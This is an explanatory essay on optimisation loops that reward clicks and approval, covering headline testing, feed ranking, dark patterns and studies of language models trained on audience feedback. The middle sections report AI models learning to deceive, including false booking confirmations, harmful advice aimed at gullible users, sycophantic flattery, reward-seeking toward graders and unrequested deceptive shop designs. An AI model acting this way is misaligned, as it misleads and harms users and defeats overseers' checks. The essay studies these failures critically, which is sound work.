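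The clicks Upworthy won by withholding information in its headlines proved less valuable over time than they first appeared. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?* recounts that Facebook noticed its users spent less time with clickbait and changed its algorithm to show them less of it, which wrecked Upworthy's business model. Facebook could see that users spent less time with clickbait because it measured time as well as clicks. Matias and colleagues recall that Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised in 2015, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year".

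### Experiments in which clickbait did not win

Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021), in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, ran two experiments whose results go against the usual assumption that it does. In the first, 149 people each saw eight headlines and could press "read more" or "share". One headline was plain, and the other seven each used a different clickbait device, such as a question, a list or a superlative. The plain headline got 84 clicks, compared with 77 for lists, 59 for questions and 55 for headlines with words like "must" or "should". Plain headlines got significantly more clicks than four of the seven devices and did not differ significantly from the other three.

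But the headlines were about different subjects, from Iran's nuclear programme to Taylor Swift's clothes, so people may have been choosing topics. The second experiment avoided this problem by showing each of 249 people one of eight headlines for the same story about Iran. The differences in clicks were not statistically significant, but only about 31 people saw each headline, so this is weak evidence that the devices don't work. Distinguishing a 50% response rate from a 60% one would take about 385 people per headline, and the effects in the Upworthy data are far smaller than that.

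The team's third study points partly the other way. The team collected 371 published headlines, with their counts of pins and of Facebook shares, comments and reactions, and ran them through four programs that detect clickbait. With three of the programs, headlines that used lists, words like "this" or words like "why" had more engagement than plain headlines. Yet all four programs gave the same classification for only 47% of the headlines, which suggests that much of the dispute over whether clickbait works is about what counts as clickbait. Molina and Sundar gave Penn State's news service another explanation, that the devices may have become so common that they no longer stand out and that readers may have grown wary of them. This is compatible with Robertson and colleagues' finding that later Upworthy stories had lower CTRs than early ones. A loop that keeps testing would drop a device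 that stopped working, but it would also search for new ones.

Some of what wins is good writing. Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, obtained 7,371 headline tests that *The Washington Post* ran between March 2021 and December 2022. The newspaper ran them through the analytics company Chartbeat, using a bandit algorithm called Thompson sampling. If no headline had clearly won after 20 minutes, the one with the highest click-through rate was used. A respected newsroom was therefore already letting an algorithm choose its headlines, although journalists had written all the options.

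Headlines with common words and an easy, informal style got more clicks, both at the *Post* and in 22,664 Upworthy tests. The effect was tiny. At the *Post*, differences in simplicity explained about 0.3% of the variation in the differences in click-through rate. The effect was much larger in a controlled experiment in which 524 people each picked one of ten headlines to read. When the target headlines were worded simply, 69% of participants chose one of them, compared with 44% when the wording was complex. Professional journalists who took the same test showed no preference for the simple versions.

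Simplicity is the clearest case of a trait that wins clicks and often serves readers too. But a simple headline can still mislead, as in "Blackout curtains: asleep in minutes".

### Adding a language model to the test

Journalists misjudge what readers will click on, and so do other people. Ye and colleagues showed people pairs of Upworthy headlines whose click-through rates had differed significantly and asked which was catchier. Across 4,571 answers, they did no better than chance.

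Language models did somewhat better. They had to pick the best headline in each of 3,263 tests, where guessing would succeed 33% of the time. GPT-4, given instructions and at most a few examples, was right 38–40% of the time. A small open model, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, reached 46.9% after training on the results of about 12,400 other tests. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may well predict better.

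When Ye and colleagues gave GPT-4 two or five past tests in its prompt and deliberately named the wrong headline as the winner, accuracy hardly fell. With two examples, it went from about 40% to 39%. The model seems to have learned the format of the task from the examples and little about what readers like. The curtain seller's agent has more past results in its prompt, but it may be relying more on its general idea of a catchy headline than its owner thinks.

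Since no model could replace testing, Ye and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called LOLA. The trained model first predicts a CTR, m, for every headline. LOLA then treats that prediction as if it came from N earlier impressions, and gives each headline two scores:

score 1 = c/n + α√(ln t ÷ n)

score 2 = (c + mN)/(n + N) + α√(ln t ÷ (n + N))

Here n is the number of real impressions the headline has had, c is the number of clicks it has had, and t is the number of impressions so far in the whole test. The square-root terms are bonuses for uncertainty, as in LinUCB. The team set N to 1,000 and α to 0.08 after tuning on separate data. LOLA takes the lower of the two scores for each headline and shows the headline whose lower score is highest.

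Using the lower score protects against a model that predicts too many clicks. Suppose the model predicts a 2% click rate for a headline that has had 5 clicks in 500 impressions, in a test with 2,000 impressions so far. Score 1 is 1.0% plus a bonus of about 1.0%, or 2.0%. Score 2 is 1.7% plus 0.6%, or about 2.2%. LOLA uses the 2.0%, so the real clicks limit how much the inflated prediction can raise the headline's score.

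Ye and colleagues tested LOLA in simulations that generated clicks from the CTRs in the Upworthy archive, not on live readers. The table shows the percentage of extra clicks LOLA earned over three alternatives: running an A/B test and then showing the winner, using a bandit with no predictions, and showing the trained model's first choice with no testing.

| Impressions per headline | Gain over A/B test | Gain over bandit alone | Gain over model alone |
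|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With little traffic, nearly all of the gain comes from the model. A small advertiser like the curtain seller would therefore benefit most from a model trained on another site's readers. But a model trained on Upworthy's clicks would favour headlines that suited Upworthy's audience, which apparently liked vagueness, before anyone had seen the curtain ad. Ye and colleagues mention the worry that click metrics promote clickbait and note that LOLA could maximise reading time instead. They also suggest having language models write the competing headlines. With that change, and without an editor, LOLA would be a complete persuasion loop.

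### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Headline tests compare ways of presenting one article. The effects are larger on social media, where platforms choose among different messages by different people. In April 2023 Twitter, now X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited that ranking with 806 US users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all of them in random order. The second list reflects whom people chose to follow, so the differences between the lists show what the algorithm added.

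The team reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27 SD) but also a little happier (0.12 SD), and thought worse of the other side (0.17 SD). Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD.

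Participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Overall they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 SD, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. Engagement therefore matched what people said they wanted tolerably well on most subjects but poorly in politics, where the algorithm had added the most anger.

Milli and colleagues then reranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by those answers. Anger, partisanship and hostility all fell, but mainly because tweets from the other side disappeared, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before. On this evidence, asking people what they want is better than watching what they react to, but it can leave them with a more one-sided feed. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply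 without that side effect.

The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also didn't check whether the tweets were true, and a message can easily be both angry and false. For example, a study described in Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* classed about 18% of headlines on social media as "rage bait" and found that they drew far more shares and comments than other types. One such headline said that a mother had died from a COVID vaccine after a government mandate coerced her into taking it. People who share that headline may be responding to its tone or to its factual claim, and share counts don't distinguish between the two.

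### How often does the winner mislead?

The studies of negativity, vagueness and emotion didn't compare the winning messages with the facts, so their results can't show whether deception was common or rare.

Molina and colleagues came closest, by asking participants how dishonest, fake or tricky each headline seemed. In their first experiment, the plain headlines scored lowest for deception, at 3.0 on a 7-point scale, and got the most clicks. Lists scored highest, at 3.6, and came second in clicks. In the second experiment, neither clicks nor perceived deception differed significantly between headlines. These results are mildly reassuring about tricks that readers can see through, but participants would rate a headline that really deceived them as honest.

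How often a misleading message wins depends on how many of the candidates are misleading and how many extra clicks misleading people earns. Suppose a test like Upworthy's shows four headlines 3,100 times each, and the three honest ones each have a click-through rate of 1.39%. If the misleading fourth headline has the same rate, it gets the most clicks 25% of the time. If its rate is 2.3% higher in relative terms, the effect of one negative word, it wins about 29% of the time. With the 20% advantage assumed earlier for the misleading curtain message, it wins about 64% of the time. Within one round, clicks would barely select for deception in the first two cases but would select for it strongly in the third.

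The archive could help show whether inaccurate headlines won more often than the accurate ones they competed with. It includes the opening sentence of the articles, and researchers could find many of the original articles and check a random sample of headlines against them. The result would apply only to headlines that Upworthy's staff wrote and chose to test, and an agent working overnight has no staff to write or choose its messages.

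## Do language models trained on audience response learn to deceive?

Several research teams have trained language models on an audience's judgments of their messages to see whether the models become less honest. They usually do, but the effect ranges from a few extra misleading pitches per thousand to open encouragement of drug use. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers set up the audience.

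### A model that sells to Dorothy

El and Zou (2025) ran the experiment closest to the curtain seller's loop in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had language models turn Amazon descriptions of electronics products into one-paragraph sales pitches, congressional candidates' biographies into short campaign speeches, and news articles into social media posts. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

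None of the prompts contained instructions to deceive. The sales prompt instructed the model to encourage purchases "while staying true to the provided description", and the other two required it to stay faithful to the biography or to the facts.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 characters. In a sample prompt, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* has to choose between two products in an online store. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down some thoughts and picked a message. The characters didn't see the source text, so they had little chance of noticing an invented detail.

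El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages from the same source, and the one that most characters prefer becomes a training example. Training then lowers this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log P(winning message | source text)

P is the probability that the model would write that message when given that source, so a lower loss means that the model has become more likely to write like the winners. The other method, text feedback, adds the characters' thoughts:

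loss = −log P(winning message | source text) − λ × Σ log P(thoughts of character i | source text, both messages)

The sum covers all 20 characters, and El and Zou set the weight λ to 1. The model also has to predict what each character liked and disliked, which gives it far more to learn from than a vote count. The curtain seller's click log has no such feedback, though comments under an ad might provide it.

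The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. One training run took an hour or two on a single graphics processor, so an advertiser wouldn't need a research budget to do the same.

### How much dishonesty the training added

GPT-4o then checked the test messages from before and after training for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in elections and on social media). The table shows the share it flagged, averaged over three rounds of checking. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% means no improvement. "RFT" stands for rejection fine-tuning and "TFB" for text feedback.

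| Task and model | Win rate, RFT | Win rate, TFB | Flagged before training | Flagged after RFT | Flagged after TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% | 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% | 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
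| Social media, Llama | 52.8% | 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Training raised the win rate in every row, although Qwen's gain in sales was negligible. The flagged share also rose in every row except Llama on social media, where it fell. Both models used more populist language in the elections task and encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often on social media. Populist phrases such as "fight for the people" aren't deception in the sense used here, though they may be unwelcome.

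The absolute numbers are small. With text feedback, Qwen's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 13, and a count that low can easily shift by three or four by chance. The checker was also inconsistent. It flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's pitches in three runs, a wider spread than the effect of training. The clearest increase was in Qwen's misrepresentation on social media, which rose from about 17 posts to about 49, too large a change to attribute to chance.

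Some of the flagged messages are plainly wrong. A news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a model trained with text feedback wrote that there had been 80. A sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. But the disinformation check flags only numbers that aren't in the source. It would flag a correct figure from the model's training data, and it would pass the claim that curtains cure insomnia, which contains no number. Human reviewers agreed with the sales check on 18 of 20 examples. That is reassuring, but 20 examples are too few to rule out a 1% false-alarm rate, which alone would produce about as many flags as Qwen had before training.

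The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look starker than the results do. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama after text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The election figures come from different models, with the 4.9% gain in votes from Llama and the 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from the same model and training method.

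The abstract also reports gains in percentage points and harms in relative terms. With text feedback, Llama's win rate was 5.9 points above an even split, and its misrepresentation rate rose by 0.3 points. In relative terms, wins rose by 12% and misrepresentation by 14%. These increases are too close to support El and Zou's description of the harm as disproportionate.

In a repeat of the work with a second simulated audience, whose members were defined only by age, sex, education level, income and whether they lived in the city or the country, misrepresentation in sales rose again for both models and both training methods. It therefore rose in all eight cases across the two audiences, which makes the direction of the sales result more believable than any single figure in it. With the second audience, disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour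 fell slightly.

Qwen's sales results suggest that win rate and misrepresentation can change independently. With the original audience, its misrepresentation rate rose while its win rate barely changed. With the demographic audience, text feedback raised its win rate to 57.8% while misrepresentation stayed at about 1.2%. On social media, text feedback left Qwen and Llama with similar rates, at 4.8% and 5.5% with the original audience and 4.8% and 5.7% with the demographic audience. Perhaps training moves a model towards whatever its audience likes, which reduces invented numbers in a model that starts with a lot of them.

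El and Zou also tested one trained model on real people. Participants saw pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one written by Llama before training and the other after training with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy. The 38 people who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies.

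This result is still decent evidence that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, but it hardly bears on deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have misrepresented anything, so people must have preferred most of the others for different reasons.

El and Zou presented the paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2026. No other team appears to have published a replication. A reader commenting on *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, mocked the "spurious precision" of a figure like 188.6% more disinformation. The reader had a point, since that figure describes a rise from 17 posts to 49.

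### Learning whom to deceive

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) saw much worse behaviour in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a model on its own latest conversations and gave it users who rewarded bad advice.

In each round, the current model talked to thousands of simulated users. Another model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that can learn from good and bad examples without needing matched pairs, then made the liked replies more likely and the disliked ones less likely. The updated model began the next round. The team did this in four settings.

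| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as heroin on the night a food critic visits | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see that | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of making one |
| Action advice | The user is unsure about something risky, such as skipping transplant medication | Play down the danger |
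| Political questions | The user hints at a political view and asks for an opinion | Agree strongly, even about violence |

The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well in nearly all of these conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the plainest case of deception, the booking tool's error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the model still congratulated a couple on an anniversary booking it had not made.

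Since few real users would reward such advice, the team then made almost all of the therapy users sensible. Each conversation began with notes about the user. For 2% of users, the notes described someone gullible, and those users rated harmful advice highly. Everyone else rewarded good advice. The trained model behaved harmfully towards the gullible users and well towards the rest.

In one pair of test conversations, a chef called Mateo sent the same message about shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for recognising the problem and offered to help him find its causes. When they described him as gullible, the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he needed to assert his dominance.

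This resembles the contextual bandit that showed the misleading curtain ad only to people who slept badly, except that the model picked up the cue from ordinary text, so nobody had to turn the readers into lists of numbers. A blog post about the work, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the number of gullible users probably matters more than their share. If only 2% of a million readers were gullible, a loop would still have 20,000 examples to learn from. The cues in the main experiment were unusually plain, though, and the models had a little more trouble telling users apart in some of the follow-up tests with subtler differences.

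### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to every round of training, but harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. The therapy model trained this way scored better on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so the safety data mainly made the model look safer. Those tests were poor at detecting harmful behaviour anyway, since the harmful model scored no differently from the original model when 2% of users were gullible.

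They also tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This reduced harm in some settings but failed in others, for two reasons.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model became harmful by learning from the ones that passed. Among the replies mild enough to get through, the slightly more harmful ones still tended to get higher ratings, and the model extrapolated from that pattern to replies far more harmful than any it had trained on. An operator who removes every false headline from a loop's records could have the same problem if the most exaggerated of the remaining headlines keep getting the most clicks.

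In the booking setting, the filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, so the model learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter didn't recognise as harmful. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried about the subtitles. The model agreed that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a short film or a trailer first. It didn't mention that the booking tool had failed. Because every statement in that reply is defensible, it is much harder to catch than a false confirmation.

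Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. When trained models reasoned before answering, they occasionally wrote about exploiting the user's weaknesses, but far more often they justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the model had information that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, yet it wrote that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right".

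### What a simulated audience can show

These experiments show that repeated training will teach a model to lie about bookings if some users reward such lies. That is useful to know, and researchers could hardly test it by giving drug advice to real people. A simulation is also an easy way to discover that a safeguard fails.

Williams and colleagues' simulation can't show how many real people would reward the lies. The booking tool failed every time, the conversation ended before anyone could turn up at the restaurant, and simulated users who took a harmful risk consistently enjoyed it. The team acknowledges that only experiments in real use could establish how often such behaviour arises. They point to an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a model trained on evaluators' approval misled real people in lower-stakes tasks.

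A simulated audience also reflects the preferences of the model that plays it. Twenty characters played by GPT-4o-mini may disagree much less than 20 people would, and El and Zou note that such an audience may favour writing that resembles the model's own. They accept that training on real people's feedback might produce less deception, because real customers know things about products, return them and leave bad reviews. This is only mildly reassuring for the curtain seller's agent, because its readers click before they can check anything.

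The simulation might closely resemble a real market in which people let AI assistants do their shopping. Language models would then be reading the sales pitches, so training a seller on simulated customers would be close to training it on the actual ones.

### Thumbs up for flattery

A case with real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that the new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

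OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later, longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the thumbs signal and the other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before the release are especially relevant to persuasion loops. Automated tests looked good, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' response.

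Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with over 40 current and former OpenAI employees. People in the A/B test were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. The team responsible for its tone had objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave the test results more weight.

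Some of this behavior was deceptive as well as ill-mannered. After the release, a user asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential. The user was joking, but someone who asked sincerely could have formed a false belief about their prospects.

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so the episode isn't a clean experiment. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. But OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, and blames the balance between signals. Even on OpenAI's view, the curtain seller's loop is in a worse position, because clicks are its only reward and no other signal balances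 them.

ChatGPT's users also corrected the mistake quickly. They had long conversations with the model, compared their experiences in public and complained within days. People who scroll past a misleading headline have little reason to do any of that.

Restoring the March version did not entirely solve the problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. OpenAI promised to block future launches over concerns about a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. But commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that a newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

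### Real people and checked facts

OpenAI did not publish figures on whether the update made ChatGPT less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) did measure accuracy. In the study, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. Another model then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

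In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model chose one. The language model did not change, so the system only selected from its replies, which nobody had read beforehand. With two Llama models, this method raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

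Not every kind of persuasion training made the models less accurate. Fine-tuning them on transcripts of especially persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points without significantly changing how persuasive the models were.

Larger drops in accuracy appeared without any training by the researchers. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Judging by the dates, OpenAI probably restored this version after the April episode. The thumbs-up reward is unlikely to explain this second drop, because OpenAI introduced it only in the April update.

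The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0% inaccurate. A person talking to one of the most persuasive systems would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average conversation.

Yet the inaccurate claims don't seem to have been what made the models persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more claims were more persuasive, and there was no sign that inaccurate claims had any effect beyond adding to the number of claims. People may respond to being given many facts, and a model pushed to give more facts may get more of them wrong.

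If that is right, an operator could remove the false claims without losing much persuasive power. A loop could also become less truthful even when its audience has no preference for falsehood, because the audience rewards something else that brings errors with it, and a system that measures only the response does not penalize the errors. It is unclear how far this applies to advertising, because the participants were paid and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which leaves room for far more claims than a headline does.

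### Models that track their grader

El and Zou, like Williams and colleagues, mostly trained models with about 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than those an advertiser could use now. A stronger model might be more firmly honest, or better at working out what its audience rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that training can make a capable model much more sensitive to what it believes will earn a high score.

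The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

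The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 during training. In a related test on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, and a version trained to reward hack shifted by an average of 86.

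These results come from models without the safety training a released product would have, and they concern graders rather than readers. But in the curtain seller's loop, readers grade the headlines by clicking. The agent's prompt contains every past headline with its click-through rate, so a capable model can easily infer what gets rewarded. Højmark and colleagues' method could test how such a model would respond. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents reporting that shoppers click on exaggeration, fine-tune another on documents reporting that they avoid it, and compare the headlines the two copies write.

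## Do manipulative designs pay, and have regulators punished them?

If the curtain seller lets the agent edit the page the ad links to as well as the headline, the agent can change how people buy, subscribe and cancel. Researchers have measured how much dark patterns earn on such pages, and regulators have obtained a few companies' own test results.

### What dark patterns earn

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) reports two large experiments with representative samples of US adults. In the first, people taking a privacy survey were told that they now had an identity theft protection plan, free at first and then charged monthly, unless they declined it. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, with buttons that read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options", and anyone who chose "Other options" had to state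 that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns, and those who tried to decline also had to wait through screens about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question.

The plain version kept 11.3% of people in the plan, the mild version 25.8% and the aggressive version 41.9%.

These effects are much larger than those in headline tests. An agent would need about 2.1 million impressions per headline to detect the effect of one negative word. By the same formula, it would need only about 110 visitors per page to detect the difference between the plain and mild versions. The curtain seller's ads bring roughly 200 people an hour to the website, so if dark patterns worked as well there, an agent comparing the two pages would have a reliable answer in just over an hour.

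The aggressive page provoked a strong backlash, but the mild one did not. An agent that optimises only for sign-ups would choose the aggressive page. If the owner noticed the angry customers and added complaints to the metric, the agent might choose the mild page over the plain one, because the mild page more than doubles sign-ups and hardly anyone objects. People with less education were also significantly more susceptible to the mild patterns, so an agent that could personalise the page might learn to show them to the people least likely to resist.

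In the second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested dark patterns individually. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people were buying worked moderately well, while messages urging people to act now did not sell more of a costly service. In both experiments, the price of the plan made almost no difference when dark patterns were present.

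A field test with paying customers gave a similar result, which matters because people clicking through a survey may be more careless than people spending their own money. In 2015 StubHub, a ticket marketplace, showed some US customers the full price from the start and showed others a lower price, adding fees only at checkout. The economists Thomas Blake, Sarah Moshary and colleagues reported in 2021 that customers who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to buy. Showing fees late also raised spending among experienced users.

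StubHub's test measured revenue, which is much closer than clicks to what a business wants, and the page that hid the fees still earned more. The curtain seller could therefore make the obvious fix to a bad proxy metric, replacing clicks with sales, and still end up with a page that misleads people about the price.

### How many shops use them

For *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), Mathur, Acar and colleagues built a program that visited about 11,000 popular shopping websites, opened about 53,000 product pages, added items to carts and went to the checkout. Software grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers read through the groups looking for dark patterns. They found 1,818 on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those visited.

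Mathur and colleagues point out that this is an undercount, because the program collected only text and only a sample of each site's pages. It would have missed an option to refuse that was printed in pale grey, for example. The team identified 234 cases of deceptive behaviour on 183 sites, such as a discount that appears to be about to expire but starts again whenever the customer reloads the page. Most of what the program found was not demonstrably false.

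More popular shopping sites were more likely to have dark patterns. The patterns may have helped these shops grow, but large shops also have more promotions and more staff to run tests, so the correlation doesn't show whether dark patterns are profitable.

The team also found 22 outside companies that supplied ready-made dark patterns. Two of the companies openly advertised features for showing deceptive messages. A shop owner could install one of these products without designing anything deceptive or fully understanding what it does. An agent with permission to add plug-ins could do the same, and would then show customers false messages that neither it nor the owner had written.

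### Deceptive designs that nobody requested

A loop can only promote designs it has been given, so it matters which designs a language model produces before any user has clicked. *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 20 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to build pages for a fictional shoe shop. Ten built a product page and ten built a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each person then asked ChatGPT, in two further rounds, to increase sales or sign-ups.

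The researchers wanted ChatGPT to choose the methods, so they excluded participants whose final request named a page element such as a button, specified a change such as enlarging something, or used a word like "force".

In 14 of the 20 cases, the first page contained no deceptive design. After the two further rounds, every page contained at least one, and the average was five. The worst page went from one deceptive design to nine, including invented reviews, low-stock warnings, limited-time offers and a table that used made-up data to compare the shop's own shoe with its competitors. ChatGPT described its methods openly, offering one participant a countdown timer to create "a fear of missing out", but it never warned that the designs might mislead customers. Only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the social implications.

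This is close to a persuasion loop without the click data. One participant told ChatGPT that the website was "still not performing as we expected sales-wise", which is roughly what an agent would conclude from poor click data. The participant had no sales figures, because no customer saw these pages. ChatGPT added deceptive designs merely because someone asked for better results.

The count of 20 makes some of the pages seem more alarming than they are. A mock-up needs sample text, and a discount is deceptive only if the shop doesn't honour it. The count also includes placing the shop's own shoe first, which most customers would expect. However, invented reviews would plainly deceive people if they went live. A person preparing the page for launch might replace them, but an agent that publishes its own work overnight might not.

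The researchers' smaller check of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that the problem extended beyond ChatGPT. According to heise online's *Generated online stores*, the OpenAI and Anthropic models used such tricks particularly often.

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test without participants. They had four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) write code for 1,080 parts of an online shop, including shopping carts, membership forms and search panels. A third of the prompts gave no goal beyond building the part. Another third added seven usability rules, such as giving clear feedback. The rest added nine business goals, such as maximising sales, conversion rate and ad click-through rate. Designers then examined every part, and the team counted a deceptive design only if at least two designers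 agreed on it.

With no added goal, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one deceptive design. The business goals raised this share to 68.3% and the total number of deceptive designs from 294 to 504. The usability rules lowered the share to 46.7%, which was not a statistically significant change. The business goals were ordinary marketing metrics that a company might well give to an agent, and none of them mentioned deception.

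All 72 banners advertising deals contained a deceptive design, as did 96% of membership sign-up forms and 82% of membership cancellation screens, compared with 6% of search panels. Some cancellation screens offered only a button to pause the membership. If the curtain seller's agent tried to sell a monthly cleaning plan, it would be working on some of the parts where deceptive designs were most common.

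The 52.5% figure depends on a broad definition of deceptive design. About a fifth of the deceptive designs were uses of colour, such as a red button, that the coders judged to be an attempt to influence customers' emotions. The coders often relied on the model's own explanation, since the prompt asked every model why it had made its choices. Few people would call a shop deceptive for having a red button. Another tenth or so were missing information, often a sign-up form without a privacy notice, which a real shop might print elsewhere on the page.

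The increase under business goals is more informative than the level, because the coders applied the same definition to all the prompts. But a model told to maximise sales is more likely to explain its red button as a way to attract clicks, and that explanation could lead the coders to count a button they otherwise wouldn't have.

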